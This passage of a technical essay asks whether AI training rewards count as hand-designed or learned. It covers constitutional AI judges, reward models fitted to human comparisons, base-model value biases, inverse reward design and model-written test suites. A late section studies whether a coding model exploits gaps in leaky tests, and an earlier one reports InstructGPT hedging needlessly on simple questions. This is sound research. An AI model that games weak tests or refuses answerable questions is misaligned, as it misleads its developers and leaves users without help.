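| Rubric items | not learned | learned | partly learned |
| Item scores | learned | learned | not learned, if general-purpose training doesn't count |
| Fitted weights | learned, though readable | learned | learned |
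| Manual changes to weights | not learned | not learned | not learned |

The row for rubric items is hard to classify as hand-designed or learned. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items, but it was paraphrasing a document that Anthropic had already written, much as the engineer's language model turns a dictated table into code. The editing agents also revised the wording by trial and error, checking each revision on fresh responses to see whether the item still separated the responses people had preferred from those they had rejected. Data therefore had some influence on text that looks purely explicit.

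Changing the weights changed how the trained models behaved, so the substitution test gives a clear result for the weights. The test is less informative about the constitution, because Gaebler and colleagues never replaced it with a different one. The judge did vary, and so did the sign of the sycophancy weight. But each model scored and ranked its own pool of candidates, and the pools differed somewhat, so some of that variation may come from the pools rather than from how the models interpreted the constitution.

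The best evidence on the compute test comes from the original Constitutional AI experiments. Bai and colleagues gave language models of different sizes 438 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models chose correctly more often, and did better still when they reasoned step by step. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The judge can therefore improve with more computation while the principles stay the same. The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, though, so the experiments measured improvement as closer agreement with a small group of people at Anthropic.

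### Does the text or the judge decide?

The argument for calling the whole arrangement specified is that people chose the norms, can read them, and can change them by editing a sentence. They don't need to understand how the judge works, just as a programmer can specify a program in Python without understanding the interpreter someone else built. On this view, a better judge carries out the same instructions more reliably.

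The argument for calling it learned is that the instructions are incomplete. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explains that for each comparison, a human or AI annotator has to work out what the user is asking, connect it to principles that may be vague, decide which principle takes priority if they conflict, and pick a response. The constitution contains none of these decisions, so an AI judge makes them based on its training.

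The comparison with Python can be tested, because two working Python interpreters give the same result for the same program. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges also agree with each other in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution as rules and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

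It takes only one dissenter for a panel of five to fail to agree. If each judge independently departed from the usual answer in just 13% of conversations, the panel would fail to agree about half the time. But reaching 85% would take a rate of roughly one in three, which is hard to dismiss as occasional slips. The judges also had consistent leanings. He et al. looked at cases where a broad reading of a rule and a narrow one gave opposite verdicts. All five models tended towards the broad reading by default, some more strongly than others, but on a few rules most of them favoured the narrow one.

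These were mid-sized models, and stronger judges might agree more. But agreement alone wouldn't show that the judges were following the constitution, because judges trained on similar data could share the same biases. Lyu and Rahmani cite a finding that two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same results when researchers repeated a test, with a reliability above 0.95, but were severely biased towards responses in a particular position. Constitutions don't include a rule to prefer the response that comes first, so a judge can be very consistent for reasons unrelated to its instructions.

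#### Keeping the judge and changing the text

He and colleagues also ran an experiment in the other direction. They kept one judge, prompted it to read rules in twelve different ways borrowed from legal practice, and measured disagreement among the twelve verdicts. Their measure was entropy,

D = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where P(v) is the share of readings that give verdict v. It is zero when all twelve agree. They then used a language model to reword the five rules that caused the most disagreement:

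| Original rule | Entropy | Reworded rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty (shortened) | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty (shortened) | 0.027 |

Small edits to the wording nearly eliminated the disagreement, but reducing disagreement isn't the same as making a rule clearer. It's debatable whether a response that helps someone with a spreadsheet "discourages and opposes" torture, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. The second version of the rule is easier to apply mainly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, and He and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee the interpretation the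 rule's author intended.

#### A vague rule and a precise one

One of the two rules with more than 85% disagreement requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The spreadsheet answer indicates no desires. A judge could pass it because nothing in it is selfish, or fail it because it expresses no concern for humanity. For a rule like this, the argument that the component is learned seems right, because the author's words give so little guidance that the judge's defaults determine most of the labels.

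At the other extreme, a rule might require responses to be under 200 words. Any competent judge would give the same verdict, and a developer could replace the judge with a word counter. The specified view is clearly correct here, and the language model's training makes no difference unless the model miscounts.

Lyu and Rahmani built something in between. They wrote eight exact rules for safety, such as one that labels a refusal justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked for a specific method or a list of steps. A program applies the rules and can recompute every label later without calling a language model. But Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose language model, still decides whether a topic is sensitive and whether the user asked for steps. If it gets either wrong, the rules produce a wrong label even though they are applied correctly.

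The judge gave usable answers for 192 of 200 prompts that people had also annotated, and the other eight were all harmful prompts about self-harm. A model trained on 465 of the resulting comparisons refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless ones that resembled unsafe requests. These figures don't separate over-refusal caused by misclassified prompts from over-refusal caused by the rules themselves. But the design does limit the judge to a few yes-or-no questions that people can check.

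#### Where a rule's wording runs out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the phrase "open texture" to describe how a general rule covers some cases clearly and leaves others uncertain. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes his two reasons why it is so hard to regulate the future, our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". The first means that a rule's author can't foresee every case, and the second means that she hasn't decided what she would want in the cases she didn't foresee.

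The second reason matters more for classifying rewards. If the author had a definite intention, a good judge could try to recover it, and one could still say that the author had determined the answer. Neither is possible if she had no intention about the case. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in for their own safety, then later let them out because continued confinement might do more harm. The law can support either decision, and Asimov presumably had no view on which was right.

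Open texture doesn't make every application uncertain, as the word limit shows. Principles that are each clear can also conflict, and open texture doesn't explain those conflicts. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice, where accuracy, referral to an expert and reassurance favour different responses. They examined how annotators ranked such principles in practice. Reward models fitted to human labels could closely match the annotators' priorities, while three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed from them significantly. The reward models' priorities came from data, and an unordered list of principles would not have supplied them.

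A constitution applied by an AI judge is hand-designed where its wording is precise enough that competent judges agree because of what it says. Elsewhere, the judgment depends on the judge's training. It is harder to say how much each contributes overall, partly because the answer depends on which outputs are counted.

### Principles extracted from data

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, runs the process backwards by extracting plain-English principles from people's preferences between outputs. ARGO, a related 2026 method from OpenAI researchers, aims to make existing reward models readable. Like the notes in Karpathy's "system prompt learning", the resulting principles are explicit text with learned content.

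Weir and colleagues used this idea to build their checklist of reasoning errors. They showed a language model wrong solutions, along with the correct answers where they had them, and asked what had gone wrong. This produced rubrics of about 250 items for each field. The rubrics made a judge up to 11.6% more accurate at recognising faulty reasoning. Weir and colleagues report that using such judges as rewards could raise task accuracy by up to 45% over training with an ordinary AI judge. The results approached those of training against known correct answers, with as few as a fifth of the answers. A rubric derived this way can therefore be good enough to train on, at least where correct answers are available.

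Some constitutions are partly hand-designed and partly learned. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Statements with enough support went into the constitution after the developers had filtered and rephrased them. People wrote every statement, but voting data determined which ones were included. He et al. went further in one version of their rewording experiment, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite rules. They rewarded it for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original text. The resulting rules read as if a careful committee had written them, but their wording came from optimizing that reward.

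An extracted principle could easily match a human-written one word for word. Suppose an editor writes "prefer thorough answers", and an extraction method derives the same sentence from a set of human comparisons. The same judge would give the same rewards for both, as with the two identical twelve-line programs. But a short English sentence leaves much more to interpretation than twelve lines of Python. If the annotators were biased towards long answers, they would have preferred a padded response that the editor would have rejected. Anyone clarifying the sentence later would have to choose between asking the editor and checking the comparisons, which could lead to opposite answers.

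Courts can look up legislative records to find out what a law was for. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI keeps no comparable record of how its principles came about, so a judge that is given only a principle's wording can't take its origin into account. Weir and colleagues' judge receives each checklist item together with the faulty solution it came from, as an example of the error. With a different example attached to the same item, the judge might well reach a different verdict.

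## A reward model trained on labelled comparisons

The last two steps of Constitutional AI come from an older method in which people, rather than a language model, choose between outputs. A reward model fitted to people's choices is the standard example of a learned reward. If even this component contains a lot of hand design, the line between hand-designed and learned will be hard to defend anywhere else.

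### From a backflip to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. A neural network learned to score behaviour to fit these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to score higher. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

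The researchers collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the agent at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent changed. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against it, producing InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter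 InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### How comparisons become a score

Both teams turned choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

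The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. Fitting adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If she chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and fitting pushes the scores slightly further apart. If she chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and fitting pushes the scores towards each other much more strongly. If 73 of 100 labellers chose A, a gap of about 1 would fit best.

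Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.2 and 10.2, and the probability and loss stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level, which the researchers have to choose. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

The level is usually harmless, but it can matter when the agent can end an episode early. Suppose a robot's episode ends when it falls over. If every step scores slightly below zero, the robot does better by falling early, whereas if every step scores slightly above zero, it does better by staying upright. Comparing clips of equal length can't show which level is right. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings, although they did so because an episode that ends at a fall already gives the agent a hint that falling is bad.

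### Which human choices fix the content?

Some of the decisions people make in this process determine the reward's content, and others only set up the learning. One way to tell them apart is to imagine unlimited comparisons, covering every kind of output, and a network flexible enough to fit them all. Only the choices that determine the reward's content would then still affect which outputs score higher.

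| Human choice | For InstructGPT | Would it matter with unlimited comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | researchers wrote them and answered questions in a chat room | yes |
| Who labels | about 40 contractors who passed a screening test | yes |
| Which outputs people compare | mostly answers from the fine-tuned model, largely to customers' prompts | no |
| Model class | a network of 6 billion parameters, built from GPT-3 | no |
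| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | a fixed formula with a hand-set strength | yes, but it is a separate component |

The screening test brought some of the researchers' own judgement into the labels, separately from the instructions given to labellers. Candidates ranked several outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often the candidates agreed with the researchers' rankings, using a soft cutoff of 75%. A candidate with very different taste would therefore have been less likely to get the job. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

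The two rows marked "no" assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite set, the choice of outputs can determine what the reward model gets wrong, as happened with the Pong agent. The choice of network can too, because the network has to guess about outputs that nobody compared. So "only sets up the learning" is a claim about what would happen with enough data, and finding out how much is enough takes an experiment.

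Some hand-designed choices kept the games' own reward out of the learned one. Atari games display a score, and a reward model could have learned to read it off the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle.

The drift penalty is different because it adds to the number that training raises. For a prompt x and an answer y, the total is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

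where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as before costs 2.3β. Ouyang and colleagues added this term to stop training from overoptimising the reward model, which is also the danger Byrnes sees in learned classifiers. The formula is hand-designed, although it refers to a model that was itself learned.

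β has a surprisingly large effect on what the labels lead to. In theory, the policy that best balances the two terms gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Take the two answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose the starting model gave them equally often. At β = 1, the policy prefers the first by 73 to 27, exactly the labellers' ratio. At β = 0.1, it prefers it by about 22,000 to 1. The labels are the same in both cases, and a hand-set number decides whether a moderate majority stays moderate or becomes a near-certainty.

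### Labellers with a rulebook

People write labelling instructions to determine which outputs win. Christiano and colleagues published theirs. To train Hopper to move forward, contractors had to compare clips first on the robot's movement to the right. If two clips were roughly tied, the one in which the robot's centre was higher won. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines of code, but would have to decide what counts as a rough tie.

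If labellers apply such a rule mechanically, the reward model counts as learned under the form and fitting tests, but the labels contain only the rule. It seems fair to say that the network has learned a specification, as a student learns the rules of chess.

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human labellers with a program that always chose the clip that earned more of the benchmark's hand-written reward. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 of these automatic labels nearly matched agents trained directly on the hand-written reward. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the directly trained agents, even though the hand-written reward was also the measure of success.

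The researchers suspect that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. If so, the model learned intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, which the Dota team had to write by hand, while a human-written formula still defined the goal. A reward model can therefore improve on a specification while still relying on it to define success.

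A fitted score can also fail to reproduce the rule. Suppose three clips show Hopper moving 10, 9 and 8 centimetres to the right, with its centre lowest in the first and highest in the third. Labellers treat distances within 1.5 centimetres of each other as tied and then choose the clip with the higher centre. The second clip beats the first and the third beats the second on height, but the first beats the third on distance. No three scores can put each winner above its loser. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives all three clips the same score, even though every pair has a winner under the rulebook.

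#### How much did InstructGPT's instructions decide?

The instructions for comparing language model answers also set out rules, but applying them takes more judgement. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from those they used in their final evaluations. For most tasks, labellers had to rank truthful and harmless answers above helpful ones. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. These rules are precisely structured, but labellers still had to judge what counted as "much", "slightly" and "harmless". In borderline cases, they were told to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

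If a developer shows people two answers and asks only which one they prefer, there is almost no rulebook, and nearly all the reward's content comes from the labellers. Under the substitution test, replacing these labellers can change the rewards, and there are no rules to replace. If they were applying a mechanical rulebook, replacing them would change nothing, while replacing the rules would change the rewards.

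InstructGPT's reward model was somewhere between hand-designed and learned, and the evidence doesn't show where. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, then reversed their priorities for the evaluations. A one-paragraph change like this to the instructions should change many labels on harmful requests. But the researchers didn't train a separate reward model under each order, and they wrote that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

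"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports a test of whether reward models can predict the choices of labellers they weren't trained on. The labellers were divided into five groups, and models fitted to the choices of four groups were tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data, so the learned preferences weren't peculiar to a few people. But all five groups had the same instructions and had passed the same screening, so the test can't show whether the preferences they shared came from the instructions or from similar taste.

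Pairs of these labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Individual judgement could explain much of the disagreement, but some of it may come from answers that were almost equally good, where even a clear rule wouldn't help much.

Particular instructions to labellers may have influenced the trained policy. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from telling labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know.

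The other hint comes from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only after that. Human labels then worked significantly better than labels generated by a program. The researchers credit the instruction, which they found more useful than a hand-coded bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's reward. There was only one run with human labels, but if they are right, a short instruction to the labellers served the same purpose as a reward term.

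The instructions therefore specify the reward to the extent that different labellers following them would make the same choices. For Hopper, the instructions determine nearly every choice. For InstructGPT, they may determine the clear cases, such as an answer that ignores the question, while much of the rest depends on the labellers' own judgment. The fitting test correctly counts both reward models as learned, but it doesn't show how much of each reward the instructions specify, which is what a critic would most want to know.

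### What the base model contributes

Researchers have directly tested the table's optimistic "no" for model class. A developer normally builds a reward model from an existing language model, so the network already contains a great deal before training on comparisons begins. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

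They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then looked at words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

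Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern flipped, as one would expect if the models differed in values and not just in vocabulary. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

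Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and using the same data and training settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training and narrowed early on. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

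More data reduced the base model's influence, which seems to be fairly good evidence that the base model only sets up the learning. But in an exploratory test with a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

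Larger models may not solve the problem either. The difference between "Love" and "Freedom" was already present in the language models, and it generally grew with their size. Christian and colleagues didn't train large reward models under controlled conditions, so this evidence is only suggestive. They also looked mainly at one-word answers and one pair of values, and a reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" might still rank two full answers about tax law correctly.

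The result matters for classification because people use "learned reward" in two senses. The values that came with Llama are learned in a broad sense, since they came from fitting on huge amounts of text. But they didn't come from the comparisons, and no labeller or researcher chose them for this purpose. The fitting test has a clause about purpose, so it would count only the part that the comparisons changed as learned. The starting model also influences the finished policy through the drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to what that model already did.

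### Labels without preferences behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that some labels used to train reward models, especially those about values, do not reflect preferences the labellers already held. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Their answers can look almost random when they are asked again months later. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

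In two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, some participants rated identical or very similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where participants rated how harmful requests were, one gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

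More than a few people showed such swings. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of PluriHarms requests in which both requests meant the same thing, and in 16.7% of cases a participant's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. The errors also tended in one direction, with the less consistent half of the participants rating requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent participants reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

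These figures come from ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. The person who gave the greeting 10 and then 100 might have used the scale carelessly and still preferred that greeting to an insult every time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements about clear differences in quality reflect stable preferences, and leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model.

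Even if they are right about many labels, the reward model would still be learned, since the fitting procedure treats careless clicks and considered judgements the same way. But it would be harder to claim that the model was learned from people's preferences, which is how Mathewson hopes to get rewards for tasks that nobody can program. And if people form a preference in response to the question, then whoever words the question influences the answer. This gives the developer more influence over the reward than the instructions alone would suggest, though nobody planned it and the developer may not know about it. Gaebler and colleagues' biased-label experiment, in which ordinary reward models picked up gender stereotypes from their labels, shows how easily such influence could affect a policy.

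### A hand-written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward can also be treated as one more piece of data to learn from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as an observation about what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She tests the robot on ground with dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. She never thinks about lava, so a robot that optimises her reward as written may later drive straight through some.

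Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces behaviour she truly wants in the world she had in mind. If w* stands for her true preferences and w̃ for the reward she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training])

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and is unrelated to the drift penalty. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃. Suppose two candidates for w* are identical except that one penalises lava and the other gives it no weight. There was no lava in training, so both explain Alice's choice equally well. If the robot considered them equally likely before it received the reward, it still does afterwards. It therefore remains uncertain about whether lava is bad, and a cautious robot will go round it. In simulations, cautious robots avoided such unforeseen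 terrain better than robots that took the reward literally.

Singh, Lewis and Barto start with a measure of fitness and search for the reward that scores highest on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer has already done this search imperfectly, and they work backwards from the reward she chose to infer the fitness measure.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to almost anything a person does around a robot, including switching it off. Each act is a choice from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

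P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the true reward of the behaviour that c corresponds to, and the sum runs over all the options c′. For a comparison, the options are the two clips. With two options and β = 1, the formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. For a hand-written reward, the options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and each corresponds to the behaviour it would produce. Comparing two outputs and writing a reward function are then both choices that carry information about the same hidden preferences.

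#### Does this dissolve the line?

There is quite a good case for counting a hand-written reward as training data. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations runs Alice's reward in the training world, records the resulting behaviour, and treats it as though she had demonstrated it β times, so her code is used as data. The reward that the robot infers is learned under the fitting test, even though it was learned mainly from a program that a human wrote.

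Learning a reward also doesn't guarantee that it matches what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred from pairwise choices as a proxy for the designer's true reward, just as a hand-written one would be. Designers therefore probably shouldn't base the line on the assumption that learning captures people's real goals while code only approximates them.

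But the two kinds of reward differ in practice, even though they share a formula. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on plus or minus one exactly as written, without inferring what the programmers might have meant, so the code fully specified the reward. Alice's robot uses the same kind of code as an input to an inference about what was meant, so its reward differs from the code and includes doubt about lava. Rewards should therefore be classified by how a system uses the code.

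That further step requires its own hand design, because someone has to choose the possible true rewards, their initial probabilities, and how competent to assume the designer was. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the possible true rewards needn't be the same as the rewards a designer could write, so the list of options in the code doesn't determine which true rewards to consider. The options in a comparison are shown on the screen, but with a written reward somebody has to guess what else the designer considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences.

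Inverse reward design therefore changes how a system uses a written reward, but it doesn't remove the distinction between hand-designed and learned rewards. It does mean the forecast could come true in an odd way. If developers treated their reward code as evidence of what they want, every system could have a learned reward while people wrote just as many reward functions as before. Mathewson's complaint about the labour would still apply, because Alice would have to write a new reward function for the next job.

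## Tests and reward code written by a model

A language model could write Alice's next reward function, as one did for the button-pressing robot in Eureka. Developers also have models write the tests used to decide whether software works.

### How passing a test becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. For code, it usually works like this:

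1. The model reads a problem, such as "write a function that returns the median of a list".
2. It writes several candidate programs.
3. A verifier runs each candidate on a suite of tests. A simple test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return.
4. A candidate that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other candidate gets 0.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed.

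A common training method called GRPO carries out the last step by comparing each candidate with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is the candidate's reward and A is how strongly training encourages it. If two of eight candidates pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two that passed get about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass, none of them is better than the average, and the problem teaches the model nothing, even if some of the eight programs are wrong.

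### Where the tests come from

People write some of the tests, such as the roughly three that come with each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Other tests come from existing software. SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models, takes real bug reports from public repositories and checks a model's fix with the project's own tests.

A model can also write the tests, which the developer usually filters. She runs each test on a reference solution, a program she trusts to be correct, and discards any test that the solution fails. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a method for generating tests for programming contests, relies on such solutions, called oracle programs in the paper. If there is no trusted solution, a model may have to write the reference solution too, for example as a slow program that tries every possibility.

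The filter removes tests with wrong answers, but it can also make a suite too dependent on one solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how the developers of the SWE-ABS method generated extra tests for 500 bug-fixing tasks, using the reference fix as a guide. They then found that 53 tasks had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference fix, so a different but equally good fix could have failed. They revised or removed these tests.

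### A wrong median function that earns full reward

The median of a list is its middle value once the list is in order. If the list has an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the value at position n/2, rounded down and counting from zero:

| Input | Correct median | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [5] | 5 | 5 |
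| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [9, 1, 7, 4, 7] | 7 | 7 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 |

If the suite contains only the first three tests, the program earns full reward. Filtering the tests against a reference solution doesn't help, because all three are correct. Adding a list of even length might not help either. In [1, 3, 3, 8], for example, the middle two values are equal, so the wrong program still gives the right answer.

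The model that writes the tests could make the same mistake and add a test that expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The filter would remove this test. Without the filter, every correct program would fail the suite and the wrong one would pass.

Gaps like this differ from random noise because the wrong median program would pass the odd-length suite every time. Earlier experiments found that training tolerates a verifier that gives the wrong verdict at random up to 15% of the time, because random errors average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much gaps in the tests matter by training a small coding model on 250 MBPP problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the others used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

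The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger suite. Zhang checked them all and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems than those trained on the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The model had been writing the same wrong programs before training, and they didn't become more common, which suggests that it hadn't learned to exploit gaps in the tests. But Zhang used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short runs, and a more capable model might find gaps that these missed.

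Developers can also look for the gaps before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts correlated at 0.80 with the false rewards the model later received on each problem.

### Applying the five tests to a test suite

Take a suite that a general-purpose model wrote in one go and that nobody edited:

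| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form | not learned | the suite is ordinary code |
| Author | learned | no human wrote it |
| Fitting | not learned | nobody optimised it, and the model's own training served other purposes |
| Substitution | depends how far back one goes | editing a test changes the rewards, but replacing the model does so only if the new one writes the suite again |
| Compute | not learned | a faster computer returns the same verdicts |

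When an AI judge applies a constitution, a person has written the text and fitted weights turn it into a score. Model-written tests roughly reverse this, because fitted weights produce the text and an ordinary Python interpreter turns it into a score. The tests also leave much less to interpretation. The judges in He and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a response complied with a principle, but two laboratories that run the same tests on the same program should nearly always get the same result.

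#### Does the model pass on human conventions?

One could still argue that people designed these tests indirectly. A model asked to test a median function will probably try an empty list, a single value, some repeated values and some negative numbers. Programmers have tested these cases for decades, and the model learned from their test files. The problem statement also determines the right answers. The median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5 whoever writes the test, so the model only chooses which lists to try.

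*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mostly from model-generated data missed far more of the bugs in human-written code than of those in model-written code. The researchers think such suites reflect the errors and biases of the models that wrote them, and neglect typical human mistakes such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that stores it. If models mainly passed on human conventions, their tests should be good at catching human programmers' mistakes, so in this case at least, the conventions didn't fully carry over. Newer models may well do better.

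In larger software projects, the test writer also has to decide more that the problem statement doesn't specify. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a coding benchmark, gives an example in which a program has to report an application's name. The instructions said to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two coding agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. When a model writes a test like this, it decides what the software should do, perhaps without any human having considered the question.

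It seems best to call model-written tests specified but not hand-designed. People influenced them through the problem statement and the training data, but nobody chose the inputs or, in cases like "Sample.app", the required behaviour. Whether the tests are also learned depends on how the model came to write them.

### One attempt, a search or a trained writer

People use "model-written" for three different procedures. In the table, a "frozen" model is one whose weights nobody changes along the way.

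| Procedure | What a score affects | Learned under the fitting test? |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model writes one version | nothing | no |
| A frozen model writes several versions and a score selects one | which version survives | yes |
| Training changes the model that writes them | the writer's weights, and so everything it writes later | yes |

Filtering tests against a reference solution is a weak form of selection. It removes incorrect tests but doesn't find better ones, so it would leave a suite with three odd-length lists unchanged.

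#### Environments that a model built

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) is a fairly pure example of the first procedure. A language model writes a task for a copy of a website, such as sorting apartments by price and reporting the first one's name and price. It also writes a program that checks the site's final state and returns a reward of 0 or 1. This lets the researchers create many tasks without human labels. The program always gives the same reward for the same result, but that reward may still be wrong.

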